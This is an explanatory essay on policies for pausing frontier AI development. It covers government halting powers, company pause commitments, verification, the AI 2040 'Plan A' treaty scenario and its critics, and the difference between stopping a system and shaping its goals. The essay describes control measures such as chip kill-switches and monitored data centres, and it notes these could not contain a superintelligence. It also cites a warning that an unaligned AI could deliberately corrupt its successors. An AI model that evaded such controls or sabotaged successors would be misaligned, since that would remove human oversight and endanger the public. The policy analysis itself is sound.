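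Officials could also misuse the power to halt work. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except the one it favours. Requiring a court or a second agency to approve long halts would reduce this danger but cause some delay. The delay wouldn't matter in an emergency if the agency could halt work for a week by itself and needed approval only to extend the halt.

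Companies could pause voluntarily. Anthropic wrote in June that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It objects to pausing alone because a rival would take the lead. That objection is strong if rivals are close behind, but a company with a year's lead could pause for months and still be ahead. Anthropic also argues that a pause by one company wouldn't create the wider public decision-making it thinks is missing.

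Anthropic would not have to do anything until others accepted its offer to pause, and it would be hard to verify that they had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, the chips have many ordinary uses, and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic also says that a credible pause needs rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify agreements about complex technology, but such verification systems took decades to build.

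In September, Amodei proposed a partial solution in which leading AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this. These evaluators would have a good chance of noticing if either company broke a promise to pause, but they couldn't see what was happening at a company that refused to take part. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. Altman supported "pacing", meaning progress that is slower than it could be but still rapid.

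Some preparation doesn't require anyone to agree to a pause. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends giving the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year to write guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and help lead a group developing verification technology. IFP also wants the US to use its existing talks on AI with China to prepare verification measures. Chan and colleagues also propose emergency plans and war games. Most of this would have cost little if an intelligence explosion never came. But verification equipment that takes two years to develop would be no use to a government that ordered it after an explosion began.

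### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The most detailed proposal for a slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It describes what its authors think governments should do, without predicting that they will. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but the US and China delay it until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes most of the stages in *Introducing Plan A*:

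1. The two countries declare where their chips are and temporarily pause new training runs.
2. They move almost all chips to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. The planners think they could trace 98.5% of existing chips, because most sit in enormous buildings and sales records lead to the rest.
3. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on ability, which both countries raise at the same rate. Companies publish their algorithms but keep their trained models secure.
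4. In the mid-2030s, they stop at about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AI systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres, under constant monitoring.
5. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AI systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over such things as launching nuclear weapons. People continue to run ordinary policy, and superintelligence comes later.

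Alexander's follow-up, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, explains that the inspected chips would eventually include software that lets either country halt their work at any time. This would make a quick stop technically possible even after AI did all the research. The planners admit that the guards and monitoring in the fourth stage would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan keeps AI below that level for several years.

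*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* also discusses a full stop, called Plan S. It expresses sympathy for the idea but says that even a well-run version could plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race. It favors using the time to get help from more capable AI. Someone who expects the treaty to last, or doubts that more capable AI would help with safety, should prefer the full stop.

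*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives one co-author's estimates of the chance of a great future: 95% if the plan runs well for ten years, 50% with a crude ten-year limit on compute, and 20% with no slowdown. It also cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading in its first ten years. If collapse returned the odds to 20%, the plan's overall chance of a great future would be about 58%. These are guesses, but they show how much of the plan's value depends on the slowdown lasting. If the risk of collapse is the same every year, it is nearly 7% a year, and the slowdown would have about an 81% chance of surviving three years.

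### If the deal collapses

A collapse could leave the world in more danger than before, because under the plan companies keep building data centres while governments hold back AI software. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The planners estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

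The planners propose that each country keep its data centres where the other can easily destroy them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If one country cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's chips or force the cheater to destroy them. Forethought doubts that this would work. A country that took three days to detect cheating might still be able to stop it in 2033, but not in 2040. The cheater could also copy its best models elsewhere before losing its data centres.

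Even a country that detected cheating in time might not want to respond. If the US cheated and China destroyed its data centres, the US would destroy China's, and both would lose most of their AI-powered economy. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from launching nuclear attacks would here stop China from enforcing the treaty. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without a human decision. That would make the threat more believable, but people would be handing AI one of the most dangerous decisions there is to keep control of AI.

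Forethought leans towards doing the reverse at first, by stopping chip production and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later, but would find it very hard to persuade anyone to destroy chips worth trillions of dollars. The co-author replies that chips are easier to guard than algorithms, which leak. Extra chips would also let companies use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in words people can read. Both arguments are reasonable, and the choice depends on how stable the treaty is. If the treaty has a 50% chance of collapsing, the case for starting with fewer chips seems stronger.

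Other critics doubt the countries would ever reach an agreement. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. Inspections can show whether a country is keeping its promises, but the countries must first agree on what to promise. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no real procedure for making decisions. If inspectors disagreed about whether an experiment broke the rules, the two governments would need some way to settle the dispute before either began destroying data centres.

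A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* doubts that AI could stay at the top human level for years, and expects that with millions of such systems at work, one would produce superintelligence within a few years. This is the overshoot problem with far more researchers working just below the threshold. Plan A would address it by letting inspectors see what runs on nearly every chip. But hidden chips would remain, and the co-author puts the chance that a secret project overtakes the deal, or is about to, at around 20%.

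### Stopping a system and shaping its goals

A pause can stop a system from acting, but it doesn't change what the system will do when someone turns it back on. A company that pauses for a year and then restarts the same model with the same goals has gained only a year. One Plan A co-author therefore thinks that five years with a lot of good safety research could reduce the risk more than ten years with little, especially if researchers can study systems similar to those they are worried about.

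People can test their power to stop a system in a way that they can't test its goals. An operator can switch off a data centre as a test, see how long it takes and fix whatever went wrong. But well-shaped goals might keep working after every outside control has failed.

The two also support each other. Developers can train a system to accept correction and shutdown, and Mills reports that Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. If this works, people can keep correcting the system's other faults for much longer. But the training would have to carry over to systems that AI designs, and Ord warns that a single unaligned system could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Developers have to shape a system's goals while they can still check the results and try again. A government that first intervenes after that point may still be able to keep the system switched off,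 but would have no safe way to use it.
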